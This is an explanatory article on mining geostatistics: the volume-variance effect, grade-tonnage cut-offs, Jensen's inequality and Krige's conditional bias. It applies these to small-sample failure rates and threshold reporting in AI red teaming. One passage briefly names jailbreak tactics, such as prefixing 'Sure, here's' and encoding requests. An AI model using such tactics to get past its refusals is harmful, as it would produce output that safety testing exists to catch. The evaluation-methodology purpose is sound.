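# Volume-variance effects and cut-offs: what small samples do to reported rates of rare failures in AI red teaming

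## What are the volume-variance effect and threshold-based reporting?

The volume-variance effect means that averages over small pieces of a material vary more than averages over large pieces, although the overall average is the same. This matters in mining because engineers sample a deposit in small pieces and dig it up in large ones. If they count how many samples reach some minimum richness, they get the wrong figure for how much of the mined rock will reach it. People who test AI systems for harmful behaviour also work from small samples and compare the results with fixed limits, so their counts might go wrong in the same way.

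### A tin vein in Cornwall

*Practical Geostatistics* (Clark, 1979), a textbook for mining engineers, works through the case of a Cornish tin vein. The miners had cut nine tunnels along the vein, roughly 100 feet apart, and had taken a small chip of rock every 10 feet along each tunnel, for a total of 2,730 chips. If the lowest grade worth processing is 25 pounds per ton, about 44% of the chips fall below it.

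A mine digs blocks rather than individual chips, though. Here, the blocks are panels of 125 by 100 feet between two neighbouring tunnels. The usual estimate of a block's value was the average of the chips along the two 125-foot stretches of tunnel that border it, about 25 chips in all. Under 8.5% of these block estimates fall below 25 pounds per ton.

Both figures are correct. Suppose a block has only four chips, at 10, 15, 30 and 65 pounds per ton. Two of the four are below 25, so counting by chips classifies half of this rock as waste. The average is 30, so counting by blocks classifies none of it as waste. Averaging offsets the poor chips with the rich ones, and it also reduces the highest values. Single chips in the vein ran to 300 pounds per ton or more, while the block averages seldom passed 150.

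According to Clark, the share of the ore below 25 pounds per ton has no definite value until someone specifies the size and shape of the pieces that the miners will accept or reject. The share is 44% if the vein is divided into chips, but 8.5% if it is divided into pairs of 125-foot strips.

The smaller number is a share of block estimates, not true block grades, and every chip behind those estimates came from the edge of a block. To work out the spread of the true grades, an engineer needs to know how quickly the richness of the rock changes with distance. Danie Krige also found in the South African gold mines that blocks picked for their high estimates tend to turn out poorer than estimated.

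### The vocabulary, and why a mine classes whole blocks

The grade of a piece of rock is the share or amount of valuable mineral in it. BCIT's *Mining*, a teaching page from the British Columbia Institute of Technology, gives the example of a 100-gram chunk containing 1 gram of copper, which has a grade of 1%. The cut-off is the grade that the mine uses to separate ore from waste. A unit is anything that gets a single grade and is classified as a whole as ore or waste. The tonnage above cut-off is the amount, or share, of the deposit whose grade exceeds the cut-off. Support is the size and shape of the piece over which a measurement is averaged. The chips and blocks in the tin vein come from the same deposit and are compared with the same cut-off, so the difference in support alone changes the share above cut-off from 44% to 8.5%.

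A mine can't simply pick out the rich rock and leave the rest, partly because nobody knows where all of it is. The mine has measured only the spots it sampled, and BCIT points out that operators learn what the remainder holds when it goes through the mill. Machinery also limits selection. *Optimal Selection of Selective Mining Unit (SMU) Size*, by Leuangthong, Neufeld and Deutsch, gives the conventional definition of the selective mining unit as the smallest volume that a mine classes as ore or waste. According to the paper, a mine cannot freely remove a single unit of ore from surrounding waste, or leave a single unit of waste behind in surrounding ore. In good conditions, large equipment can sometimes dig to within a couple of metres of a boundary. The precision of selection depends on the equipment, the mining method, the direction of digging and how the minerals were deposited.

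A mine therefore counts some poor rock as ore along with the rich rock. Leuangthong and colleagues simulated a mine with a cut-off of 5% and outlined the ore as a real pit would. All the rock inside the outline counted as ore. It averaged 7.35%, but some of it was as poor as 2.5%.

They also found that the unit is less of a physical fact than the definition suggests. They looked for the block size that would correctly predict what the mill receives. Blocks of about 20 by 20 metres gave the right tonnage, but it took blocks of about 6 by 6 metres to get the right average grade. Even in mining, somebody has to choose the block size, and the right size may depend on the purpose.

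### Red teaming and the failure rate

Red teaming is testing an AI system by trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it slightly more broadly, as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and adds that red teams in AI often look for inputs that cause undesirable behaviour.

A typical attempt starts with a request that the model ought to refuse. The tester may send it unchanged or disguise it, for instance by telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's" or by converting the text to a computer encoding. The model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as harmful. The judge can be a person, a simple program that searches for certain words, or another AI model. Some judges return a score instead of a yes or no, so the tester must also set a judge threshold,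 the lowest score that counts as harmful.

Red teaming used to produce mostly descriptions of weak spots and the attacks that reach them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a shift towards numbers, especially the attack success rate, the share of red-teaming attempts that the judge counts as successful. They are wary of this shift. If one attack method succeeds in 65% of attempts and another in 40%, those figures describe the attempts somebody ran. Calling the first method better is a claim about attempts nobody has run yet, and for that claim the figures are only evidence about two underlying probabilities.

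The failure rate is the probability, *p*, that a trial of a stated kind gives a harmful output. Testers do not observe *p* directly, so they estimate it by running *n* trials, counting the *k* failures, and dividing *k* by *n*. One harmful answer in 20 trials gives an estimate of 5%.

The words "of a stated kind" matter in that definition. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the tester tries to draw out the harm, what the judge counts as harm, what sort of attacker the test assumes and how the testers sample. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

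The samples are often small. The eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 prompts each, and two of the most widely cited, HarmBench and AdvBench, have 400 and 520. The suites don't all measure the same thing, as the one with 250 prompts checks whether models refuse harmless requests. A sample of 520 prompts is reasonable for estimating a single overall rate, but dividing it evenly among a dozen kinds of harm leaves only about 43 prompts for each.

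### Holding a rate against a cut-off

A rate is useful for making a decision only when there is something to compare it with. According to Kaur, laboratories usually compare their results with those of earlier models or with fixed thresholds, and publish the outcome in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

The bluntest form of threshold-based reporting is a pass mark. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of all 31 listed types of safety risk. This amounts to a 10% cut-off on the failure rate. Tech Jack Solutions' guide to the standard puts the sample at 1,000 test questions.

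The same standard has a second cut-off, which is closer to the one used in mining. Before a company collects training data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, it must check a random sample of the content. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. As with a block of ore, the decision applies to the whole source but is based on a small sample, so acceptable content is excluded along with the bad.

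Other schemes use bands. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades chat systems from Poor to Excellent on its AILuminate benchmark. Every grade except Excellent depends on how a system's number of violating responses compares with that of a reference system: more than three times as many is Poor, and less than half as many is Very Good. Excellent has an absolute limit of under 0.1% violating responses. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, each system gets one overall grade and one for each of 12 hazard categories, so a reader can count the categories in which a system falls below, say, Good. That count is a third way of reporting against a cut-off, and it is the closest equivalent in AI testing to a tonnage because it measures how many units fall on the wrong side of the cut-off.

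The official AILuminate test uses 12,000 private prompts in each language, an average of 1,000 per category. In a category of that size, with one response to each prompt, a single violating response gives a rate of 0.1%, which is too high to be graded Excellent. MLCommons warns of "substantial uncertainty" in the results because the prompts are a sample, the models that act as judges make errors, and systems can answer the same prompt differently each time.

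Some reports give rates without any pass mark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the share of safe responses by category of harm, next to the scores of earlier models, and gives 95% confidence intervals for some tests. A reader who asks which categories got worse is still using the old model's score as a cut-off. In the tests with images, the new model did worse on hate, though OpenAI says the drop is not statistically significant. OpenAI also warns that error rates on its main set of challenging prompts do not represent average traffic, because it built the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well.

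### How far a small sample strays

The mean and the variance are enough to describe how much a rate from a few trials can vary. The mean of a set of numbers is their average. The variance, which measures how spread out they are, is the average of their squared distances from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the advantage of being in the same units as the original numbers.

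Score a single trial as 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The mean score is *p*. With probability *p* the score lies 1 − *p* away from that mean, and with probability 1 − *p* it lies *p* away, so the variance of one trial is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Now add up *n* trials. If they are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells nothing about the outcome of another, their variances add, and the number of failures *k* has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing *k* by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*². What remains is the binomial spread of an estimated failure rate:

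variance of *k*/*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

Suppose 100 harm categories all have a true failure rate of exactly 5%, and a tester runs 20 trials in each. The variance of each measured rate is 0.05 × 0.95/20, or about 0.0024, so the standard deviation is about 4.9 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. On average, about 36 categories will show no failures, 38 will show one (a measured rate of 5%), 19 will show two (10%), and seven or eight will show three or more (15% or higher). The expected average across all categories is still 5%. With 2,000 trials in each category, the standard deviation falls to about half a percentage point, and nearly all the measured rates are between 4% and 6%.

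Scatter falls more slowly with sample size in rock than in independent samples, because neighbouring pieces of rock resemble each other. In BCIT's example of an iron deposit, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for pieces of one cubic centimetre and 5 for blocks of one cubic metre. Each block contains a million of these pieces, so the standard deviation would have fallen by a factor of a thousand, instead of two, if the pieces were independent.

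Failure rates from 20 trials vary more than rates from 2,000 trials, just as chips from the tin vein vary more in grade than blocks do, though the mean is the same at both sizes. Someone who counts the categories above a 10% limit from 20 trials each may be making the same mistake as the miner who counts chips. The parallel is not exact, because a chip below 25 pounds per ton really is poor rock, while a category with three failures in 20 trials may be no worse than one with none.

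## Why does the share above a cut-off depend on the size of the unit?

A block has a single grade, the average of the rich and poor rock inside it. The share above a cut-off changes with the size of the block because averaging removes the variation within each block, and an engineer can calculate exactly how much it removes.

### Krige's relationship

A toy deposit has four equal pieces with grades of 2, 4, 6 and 12, which average 6. The squared distances from the mean are 16, 4, 0 and 36, so the variance is 14. Joining the first two pieces into one block and the last two into another gives blocks with grades of 3 and 9. Their mean is still 6, but their variance is only 9.

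The missing 5 is the variance within the blocks. Each piece in the poor block is 1 away from that block's mean, and each piece in the rich block is 3 away from its block's mean. The squares of these four distances are 1, 1, 9 and 9, and their average is 5.

The same sum works for any deposit divided into equal blocks. Krige found it in his data from the gold mines, and it has become known as Krige's relationship:

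variance of small pieces in the deposit = variance of small pieces within their blocks + variance of blocks in the deposit.

A piece's distance from the overall mean is its distance from its block's mean plus the block mean's distance from the overall mean. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Within a block, the block mean's distance from the overall mean is fixed and the pieces' distances from the block mean average to zero, so the products cancel and only the two squares remain.

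A variance can't be negative, so blocks can never vary more than the pieces that make them up. Blocks and pieces vary equally only if every block is uniform inside.

gstlearn's *Selectivity curves*, a demonstration for a geostatistics software library, shows the relationship on a small grid. It starts with 100 samples in ten rows of ten, and averages them two by two into 25 blocks. The mean is 1.531 both before and after, but the variance falls from 1.615 to 0.974. By Krige's relationship the difference, 0.641, is the variance within the blocks, about 40% of the total.

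Averaging the samples in blocks leaves the mean unchanged only because every sample goes into a block. When the demonstration instead keeps one corner sample from each block and drops the other three, it still produces 25 numbers, but their mean is 1.364.

### How fast the spread falls

Krige's relationship doesn't determine how much of the variance ends up inside the blocks. That depends on how much neighbouring pieces resemble each other.

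The usual measure of resemblance is the correlation, *r*. It is 0 if there is no tendency for the grades of two pieces to rise and fall together, and 1 if they do so in exact proportion. Suppose a block contains *m* pieces, each with variance *s*², and every pair of pieces has the same correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of their grades has two sources. Each piece contributes its own *s*², which makes *ms*² in all. Each piece also shares some variation with the *m* − 1 others, which adds *m*(*m* − 1)*rs*². Dividing the sum by *m* gives the block's grade, and divides the variance by *m*²:

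variance of the average = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*].

If *r* is 0, the variance is *s*²/*m*, the same rule that gives the binomial spread of a failure rate. If *r* is above 0, adding pieces to the block shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below *s*²*r*.

This explains why the standard deviation only halves in BCIT's iron deposit. The variance falls from 100 to 25, so *r* must be almost exactly 0.25. If the million pieces in a block were independent, the standard deviation would fall by a factor of 1,000. BCIT incorrectly gives a factor of roughly 33, which would be about right for a block of a thousand pieces.

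The table below gives the standard deviation of a block's grade, in percentage points, if a single piece has a standard deviation of 10.

| Pieces in the block | Independent pieces | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 5.00 |

With a correlation of 0.25, nearly all the reduction in variation comes from the first hundred pieces. The other 999,900 reduce it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A block of a million such pieces varies as much as an average of four independent ones. The same arithmetic applies to test prompts that are variations on one template.

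In real rock, pieces that are close together are more alike, so the correlation isn't the same for every pair. Clark prints an illustrative log of a borehole in a lead and zinc deposit, with the core cut into lengths of 1.52 metres. Thirteen lengths in a row each contain less than 0.7% metal, but the grade is 7.74% three lengths further down. Averaging two neighbours within the poor stretch changes almost nothing, because their grades are already nearly the same.

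The formula still holds exactly if *r* is the average correlation over all the pairs in the block. But a larger block contains more pairs far apart, which lowers the average. The floor therefore sinks as blocks grow, and the variance keeps falling slowly.

Clark calculates the variance of block grades from the semi-variogram, which is half the average squared difference between two grades a given distance apart. In the model she uses most, the semi-variogram rises from zero and levels off at the ordinary variance of the grades. It levels off at a distance called the range of influence, beyond which two pieces are independent. Averaging the semi-variogram over every pair of points inside a block gives the variance within the block. Subtracting that from the variance of the small pieces gives the variance of the blocks.

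Her tables also show why the definition of support includes shape. A square panel with sides 0.3 times the range of influence has the same area as a strip 0.1 times the range wide and 0.9 times the range long. The square contains 23% of the total variance, but the strip contains 42% because its ends are so far apart. Average grades would therefore vary less between strips than between squares of the same area.

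### From a smaller spread to a different tonnage

An engineer also needs the shape of the distribution to turn a variance into a tonnage. In the simplest case, the normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve), the share above a cut-off depends only on how many standard deviations the cut-off is above or below the mean.

Clark's example is an iron deposit with a mean grade of 48%. The standard deviation is 5 percentage points for samples small enough to treat as points, and the range of influence is 400 feet. The planned mining blocks are 100 by 100 by 50 feet. According to her tables, 20.9% of the variance lies within blocks of that size. The point variance is 25, so 5.225 lies within blocks and the remaining 19.775 lies between them, which gives a block standard deviation of 4.45 percentage points.

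A cut-off of 44% is 4 percentage points below the mean for both points and blocks, which is 0.8 standard deviations for points and 0.9 for blocks. If grades are normally distributed, 78.8% of the points and 81.6% of the blocks are above the cut-off. The mine will therefore send more rock to the mill than predicted from the samples. The rock will be slightly poorer, averaging 49.45% iron instead of 49.84%, because the blocks include some waste that would be excluded when counting points.

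The effect is larger in BCIT's iron deposit example because averaging over blocks removes three quarters of the variance, compared with about a fifth in Clark's example. The deposit's mean grade is 40% and the cut-off is 30%. Measured in small pieces, 15.9% of the deposit would be classified as waste, compared with only 2.3% when measured in blocks. The average grade of the material above the cut-off falls from 42.9% for pieces to 40.3% for blocks.

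Mining companies repeat this calculation for a range of cut-offs and plot the results as grade-tonnage curves. One curve shows the share of the deposit above each cut-off, and the other shows the average grade of that share. Each size of unit has its own pair of curves, so curves drawn from raw samples describe mining in sample-sized pieces.

Both Clark and BCIT note that the error reverses if the cut-off is above the mean. In Clark's iron deposit, a cut-off of 52% is as far above the mean as 44% is below it. Of the points, 21.2% exceed 52%, but only 18.4% of the blocks do, so counting points overstates the tonnage instead of understating it. At a cut-off of 48%, which is the mean, half of the points and half of the blocks are above the cut-off, so the size of the unit doesn't affect the tonnage.

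However, only the tonnage reverses. Above a cut-off of 52%, the points average 54.84% iron and the blocks average 54.43%, so the blocks are still poorer. If the grades are normally distributed, this is true at every cut-off.

### Skewed grades, and where the error changes sign

Many deposits have skewed grades, with a lot of poor rock and a little very rich rock, so the mean is higher than the grade of a typical piece. Clark treats lognormal grades, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution, as the much more common situation.

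Clark's first lognormal example is a lead and zinc deposit with a mean of 12% metal and a point standard deviation of 8. The range of influence is 15 metres and the blocks are 10 by 10 by 5 metres. About half of the variance lies within the blocks, so the standard deviation of the block averages is 5.56. In the table below, the rows for cut-offs of 4% to 10% are Clark's, and the last three come from applying her formulas to higher cut-offs.

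| Cut-off | Points above | Blocks above | Average grade of those points | Average grade of those blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 93.4% | 98.8% | 12.62% | 12.10% |
| 6% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 13.90% | 12.68% |
| 8% | 64.3% | 75.8% | 15.58% | 13.82% |
| 10% | 49.9% | 57.6% | 17.48% | 15.34% |
| 12% | 38.1% | 41.3% | 19.5% | 17.1% |
| 13.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| 20% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 28.1% | 24.9% |

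All of Clark's cut-offs are below the mean of 12%, and at each of them a larger share of blocks than of points qualifies as ore. The error reverses only above the mean. At 12%, the share of blocks is still about three percentage points higher, and the two shares aren't equal until the cut-off reaches 13.7%.

The exact crossing point follows from Clark's formulas. Write *μ* for the mean grade, *s*₁ for the standard deviation of the logarithms of the point grades, and *s*₂ for that of the block grades. The mean of a lognormal distribution depends on the spread of the logarithms as well as on their average. To keep the mean grade at *μ*, the average logarithm has to be ln *μ* − *s*²/2, where *s* is either *s*₁ or *s*₂. A cut-off *c* therefore lies

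*z* = ln(*c*/*μ*)/*s* + *s*/2

standard deviations above the average logarithm. The shares of points and blocks above the cut-off are equal when *z* is the same for both:

ln(*c*/*μ*)/*s*₁ + *s*₁/2 = ln(*c*/*μ*)/*s*₂ + *s*₂/2.

Collecting the logarithms on one side gives ln(*c*/*μ*) = *s*₁*s*₂/2, so the reversal point is

*c* = *μ* exp(*s*₁*s*₂/2).

In the lead and zinc deposit, *s*₁ is 0.61 and *s*₂ is 0.44, so the reversal is at 12% × 1.14, or about 13.7%. The exponent is always positive, so for lognormal grades the reversal is always above the mean. If both spreads are small, it is only slightly above the mean, because a lognormal distribution with a small spread is nearly symmetrical.

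Clark's second lognormal example, a low-grade uranium deposit, is far more skewed. The mean is 0.30% uranium oxide, and the point standard deviation is 1.05, three and a half times the mean. For blocks of 25 by 25 by 10 metres, the standard deviation is 0.76. Clark calculates that 62.2% of the points and 71.2% of the blocks are above a cut-off of 0.05%. At a cut-off of 0.20%, the shares are 29.1% of the points and 33.7% of the blocks, and the material above the cut-off averages 0.88% by points and 0.75% by blocks.

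Here *s*₁ is about 1.61 and *s*₂ about 1.42, so the error reverses at about 0.94%, more than three times the mean. Only about 6.5% of the deposit is richer than that, whether counted by points or by blocks. At a cut-off of 0.5%, the samples understate the tonnage, since 13.1% of the points and 14.3% of the blocks are above it. An engineer who thought the error reversed at the mean would expect the samples to overstate the tonnage at that cut-off.

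For example, a block with pieces of 5%, 5%, 5% and 45% has an average of 15%. With a cut-off of 13%, only one of the four pieces is ore, but the block as a whole is. In a skewed deposit, a few rich pieces can raise the average of a block of mostly poor rock above the cut-off, even when the cut-off is higher than the deposit's mean.

### How much depends on the assumed shape

These reversal points depend on Clark's assumption that point and block grades are both lognormal. But an average of lognormal grades isn't exactly lognormal, and a different assumption about the blocks would move the reversal points.

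*A Short Note on an Update to the Change of Support Program* (Zagayevskiy and Deutsch, 2011) compares three ways of turning a distribution of sample grades into a distribution of block grades. All three keep the mean and reduce the variance by the same chosen factor, but they have different effects on the distribution's shape.

The simplest correction, the affine correction, pulls every grade towards the mean by the same proportion. If the variance of block grades is a fraction *f* of the variance of point grades, a grade *x* becomes *μ* + √*f*(*x* − *μ*). Every grade stays on the same side of the mean, so the share above the mean doesn't change. The effect of block size on the share above a cut-off therefore reverses exactly at the mean, however skewed the deposit is.

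So "it reverses at the mean" can hold for skewed grades too, provided the blocks are exactly as skewed as the points. This is unlikely for large blocks, because averaging tends to make a distribution more symmetrical. The affine correction also gives odd results at the extremes. In Clark's lead and zinc deposit, it would imply that no block has a grade below about 3.7%, even though some points are close to zero. Zagayevskiy and Deutsch cite a textbook rule that the correction is good only when the blocks keep more than 70% of the point variance. By that rule, it would suit Clark's iron deposit, where the blocks keep 79%, but not her lead and zinc deposit (48%) or her uranium deposit (52%).

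The second method, the indirect lognormal correction, makes the distribution more symmetrical as the blocks grow. For grades that are exactly lognormal, it is equivalent to Clark's calculation. The third, the discrete Gaussian model, links the grades to a normal distribution through a series of polynomials. It also makes the distribution more symmetrical as the variance falls.

Zagayevskiy and Deutsch tried all three on the same set of gold grades. With the block variance set to 40% of the sample variance, the median block grade was 1.27 by the affine correction, 1.43 by the lognormal correction and 1.24 by the Gaussian model. At a cut-off of 1.35, more than half of the blocks would be ore by the lognormal correction but less than half by either of the others, so the mean and variance alone don't determine the tonnage.

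The error must change direction at some cut-off, whatever the shape of the distribution. If we plot the share above the cut-off against the cut-off, starting from zero, the area under the curve equals the mean grade, because grades can't be negative. Points and blocks have the same mean, so the areas under their curves are equal. If one curve is higher at some cut-offs, it must therefore be lower at others.

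### The excess over the cut-off

The error in a related quantity, the average excess, is always in the same direction. Each piece below the cut-off scores zero, and each piece above it scores the amount by which it exceeds the cut-off. The average excess is the mean of these scores, E[max(*Z* − *c*, 0)], where *Z* is the grade of a piece picked at random. It is never lower for small pieces than for the blocks they make up.

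The illustrative block, with chips of 10, 15, 30 and 65 pounds per ton, averages 30. At a cut-off of 25, going from chips to the whole block raises the share above the cut-off from 50% to 100%, but lowers the average excess from 11.25 (the mean of 0, 0, 5 and 40) to 5. At a cut-off of 35, the share falls from 25% to zero, and the average excess falls from 7.5 to zero.

The general proof uses Jensen's inequality, which concerns convex functions. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The excess is convex because its graph is flat up to the cut-off and then rises in a straight line. By Jensen's inequality, applying a convex function to an average never gives more than applying it to each value and averaging the results.

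ProofWiki's *Conditional Jensen's Inequality* states the version needed here, which applies to averages taken with some extra information in hand. The extra information in this case is which block a piece comes from. For each block,

max(block average − *c*, 0) ≤ average of max(piece − *c*, 0) over the pieces in the block.

Averaging both sides over all the blocks gives the result for the whole deposit. The two sides are equal only if no block contains pieces both above and below the cut-off. In a mixed block, the shortfall of the poor pieces cancels some of the excess of the rich ones.

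The proof doesn't use the shape of the distribution, how pieces resemble each other or where the cut-off lies. It also works for any other convex function. The squared distance from the mean is convex, so the volume-variance effect is an instance of Jensen's inequality. But the score for the share above a cut-off jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off and then stays flat, so it isn't convex and Jensen's inequality gives no guarantee about the share.

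De March and Touzi (2017) recall a theorem by Strassen that also covers the reverse direction. Suppose one distribution gives the grades of small pieces of rock and another gives the grades of blocks. Both can come from the same deposit, with each block's grade equal to the average of its pieces, exactly when every convex function has an average at least as high for the pieces as for the blocks. At the same cut-off, the tonnage can rise from pieces to blocks in some pairs of distributions that pass this test and fall in others.

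The excess is also close to what a mine's owners care about financially. If the cut-off is the grade at which a ton of rock just pays for its own processing, the excess measures the metal left over after those costs. gstlearn plots it as "conventional benefit", next to the curves for tonnage and metal. The excess equals the share above the cut-off multiplied by how far that share's average grade exceeds the cut-off.

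For Clark's iron deposit at a cut-off of 44%, the excess is 0.788 × 5.84, or 4.60 percentage points, for points and 0.816 × 5.45, or 4.45, for blocks. The points understate the tonnage by almost three percentage points but overstate the excess by about 3%. In the lead and zinc deposit at a cut-off of 10%, the excess is 3.7 for points and 3.1 for blocks, so the samples overstate it by about a fifth. At 13.7%, the tonnages agree exactly, but the excess is 2.3 for points and only 1.5 for blocks.

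All of these figures are for a mine whose operators know the true grade of each block. In practice, operators have to choose blocks using estimates from a few samples, and those estimates add errors. Dagbert (1987), in *Cut-off grades*, describes systematic differences between a deposit's real grade-tonnage curve, the estimated curve and what the mine produces. He offers no universal fix, but hopes to make economists more cautious about using estimated curves to choose a cut-off.

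## Why do units picked for high estimates disappoint?

In a mine, the blocks with the highest estimated grades usually turn out poorer than estimated, even if the samplers are careful and the estimates are right on average.

### Real spread and spread from ignorance

The support effect (another name for the volume-variance effect) and the information effect can both make a list of grades more spread out than the grades of the blocks in the ground. The information effect is the extra spread that comes from estimating a block's grade from a few samples. More sampling reduces the information effect but not the support effect, because a poor chip is still poor however many times a laboratory tests it.

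Krige (1951), in *A Statistical Approach to Some Mine Valuation and Allied Problems*, a master's thesis on the South African gold mines, brought the two effects into one sum. If the samples are a random selection from each block,

variance of block estimates = variance of true block grades + *w*/*N*,

where *w* is the variance of small pieces within a block and *N* is the number of samples per block. With one sample per block, the estimates vary exactly as much as the samples do. As *N* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and only the true differences between blocks remain. In the toy deposit with blocks of 3 and 9, the true variance is 9 and *w* is 5, so estimating each block from one random piece gives a variance of 14, the same as for the four separate pieces.

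Samplers in these mines could reach a block only from the tunnels around its edge. Krige argued that this was usually good enough, as long as nobody had used sample values to decide where to put the tunnels. But staff at many mines placed the raises, the tunnels that link one level to the next, where the levels above and below had given the highest values. Krige warned that no later calculation could remove the resulting bias.

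### How far an average of ten samples strays

A block 200 feet square, sampled every 5 feet around its edge, gives about 160 samples out of roughly a million possible ones. Many decisions were based on fewer samples, and miners sometimes started or stopped work on a rock face because of 10 or 15.

To see how much such averages vary, Krige took 3,600 samples from a section of one mine and treated them as the whole population. Their mean was 477 inch-pennyweights (grade multiplied by the thickness of the sampled rock). He then drew 60 sets of 10 evenly spaced samples. One set averaged 264. Another averaged 4,254 because it included one value of 38,767, although its other nine values were below 1,000. Even six sets of 100 samples had averages from 403 to 833. Every set came from the same population, so all of this variation is information effect.

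Krige estimated that the mean of 10 samples falls within 40% of the truth about 71% of the time, and that about 500 samples are needed for it to fall within 10% of the truth 90% of the time. Both figures are consistent with grades whose standard deviation is about 1.3 times their mean. Dividing that standard deviation by the square root of the number of samples gives a typical error of 42% of the mean for 10 samples and 6% for 500.

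### From random errors to a one-sided disappointment

The errors go both ways, so it isn't obvious why they make good blocks look too good. Suppose a third of the blocks in a mine have a true grade of 4, a third 6 and a third 8. Each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low.

| Estimated grade | True grades of the blocks with that estimate | Average true grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
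| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 and 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |

The estimates are unbiased for every block. Blocks with a true grade of 8, for example, get estimates of 6 or 10, which average 8. But the engineer sees only the estimate. Every block listed at 10 is an 8 that was overestimated, and every block listed at 2 is a 4 that was underestimated. With a cut-off of 7, the mine would select the blocks listed at 8 and 10, whose estimates average 9 but whose true grades average 7.

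This is conditional bias. McLennan and Deutsch, in *Conditional Bias of Geostatistical Simulation for Estimation of Recoverable Reserves*, define it as

E[true grade | estimated grade = *z*] ≠ *z*.

Among blocks with the same estimate, the average true grade is typically lower than the estimate when the estimate is high, and higher when it is low.

The size of the bias depends on how much of the spread in the estimates is error. The best straight line for predicting true grades from estimates is

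predicted true grade = mean + *b*(*z* − mean).

Its slope, *b*, is the covariance of true and estimated grades (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the estimates. If an estimate is the true grade plus an unrelated error, the covariance is simply the variance of the true grades. Writing *B* for that variance and using the formula for *N* samples per block,

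*b* = *B*/(*B* + *w*/*N*).

If half of the variance in the estimates is error, *b* is 0.5, and a block estimated at 4 units above the mean will actually be only 2 units above it on average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If samplers return to that block, their new average will probably be lower than the old one, even though the rock has not changed.

More samples bring *b* closer to 1. In open pits, the samples are cuttings from blast holes inside each unit. *Sampling density and grade control* (Marcotte, Groleau and Tavchandjian, 1998) notes that the plain average of a unit's samples is conditionally biased and makes a mine overestimate the profit it will recover. Extra samples generally improve the estimate, but eventually the improvement is worth less than the cost of another analysis.

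A list of estimates can have the right overall spread and still be badly biased in this sense. McLennan and Deutsch simulated a deposit with a mean grade of 1.0, so they knew the true grade of every block, and sampled it on a 20-metre grid. They then estimated the grades of blocks 10 metres across by kriging, a method of weighted averaging. When each estimate used at most 4 nearby samples, the variance of the estimates was 0.55, close to the true block variance of 0.52. But the slope was only 0.53, so a block estimated at one unit above the mean had a true grade only about half a unit above it on average.

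With up to 24 samples, the slope rose to 0.88, but the variance of the estimates fell to 0.20. The correlation between estimated and true grades works out at about 0.55 in both cases. The extra samples therefore mostly pulled the estimates towards the mean, which made the high ones less exaggerated but barely helped to separate rich blocks from poor ones. The simple formula for *b* doesn't apply here because it assumes samples from inside the block, and most of the blocks contained none.

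### The listed and true grades of Mine C

Krige measured the bias in a gold mine he calls Mine C, where grades average 4.90 pennyweights of gold per ton (a pennyweight is about 1.6 grams). He assumed that the true block grades were lognormal and that each listed grade was the average of 60 samples, then calculated how much rock of each true grade would be listed at each grade. On a logarithmic scale, the true grades have a variance of 0.184 and sampling error adds 0.037, so error makes up about a sixth of the variance of the listed grades.

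The mine also provided a check on the model, because samplers took new samples from the working faces as the miners dug. These weren't used in the original listing, so a lucky error in the first set couldn't carry over into the second. The table compares the modelled true grades with the averages from the new samples.

| Listed grade | Modelled true grade | Grade from new samples | Modelled ratio to listing | Observed ratio to listing |
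|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.76 | 3.19 | 3.21 | 116% | 116% |
| 3.45 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 107% | 108% |
| 4.43 | 4.57 | 4.78 | 103% | 108% |
| 5.42 | 5.40 | 5.69 | 100% | 105% |
| 6.41 | 6.17 | 6.49 | 96% | 101% |
| 7.41 | 6.97 | 7.21 | 94% | 97% |
| 8.41 | 7.89 | 7.76 | 94% | 92% |
| 11.20 | 9.73 | 9.11 | 87% | 81% |

The observed ratio falls at every step, as the theory predicts, but its fall from 116% to 81% is larger than the model's. Krige took most of the modelled grades from graphs, and his formula gives slightly different values, 3.09 for the first row and 9.90 for the last. Using the formula's value makes the disagreement in the last row a little worse.

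One possible reason for the disagreement is that 60 samples was only an average. Blocks with fewer samples have larger errors and are more likely to reach the top class by luck, which would lower the ratio in that class.

In the model, the listed grade equals the average true grade at 5.37, which is above the mean of 4.9. Krige's formula gives the average true grade as 1.33 × (listed grade)^0.83, so a listing that is 10% higher goes with a true grade about 8% higher. The two are equal at the mean grade multiplied by exp(*s*²/2), where *s*² is the variance of the logarithms of the true grades. This point doesn't depend on the number of samples. It is above the mean because the grades are skewed, as with the tonnage error for lognormal grades.

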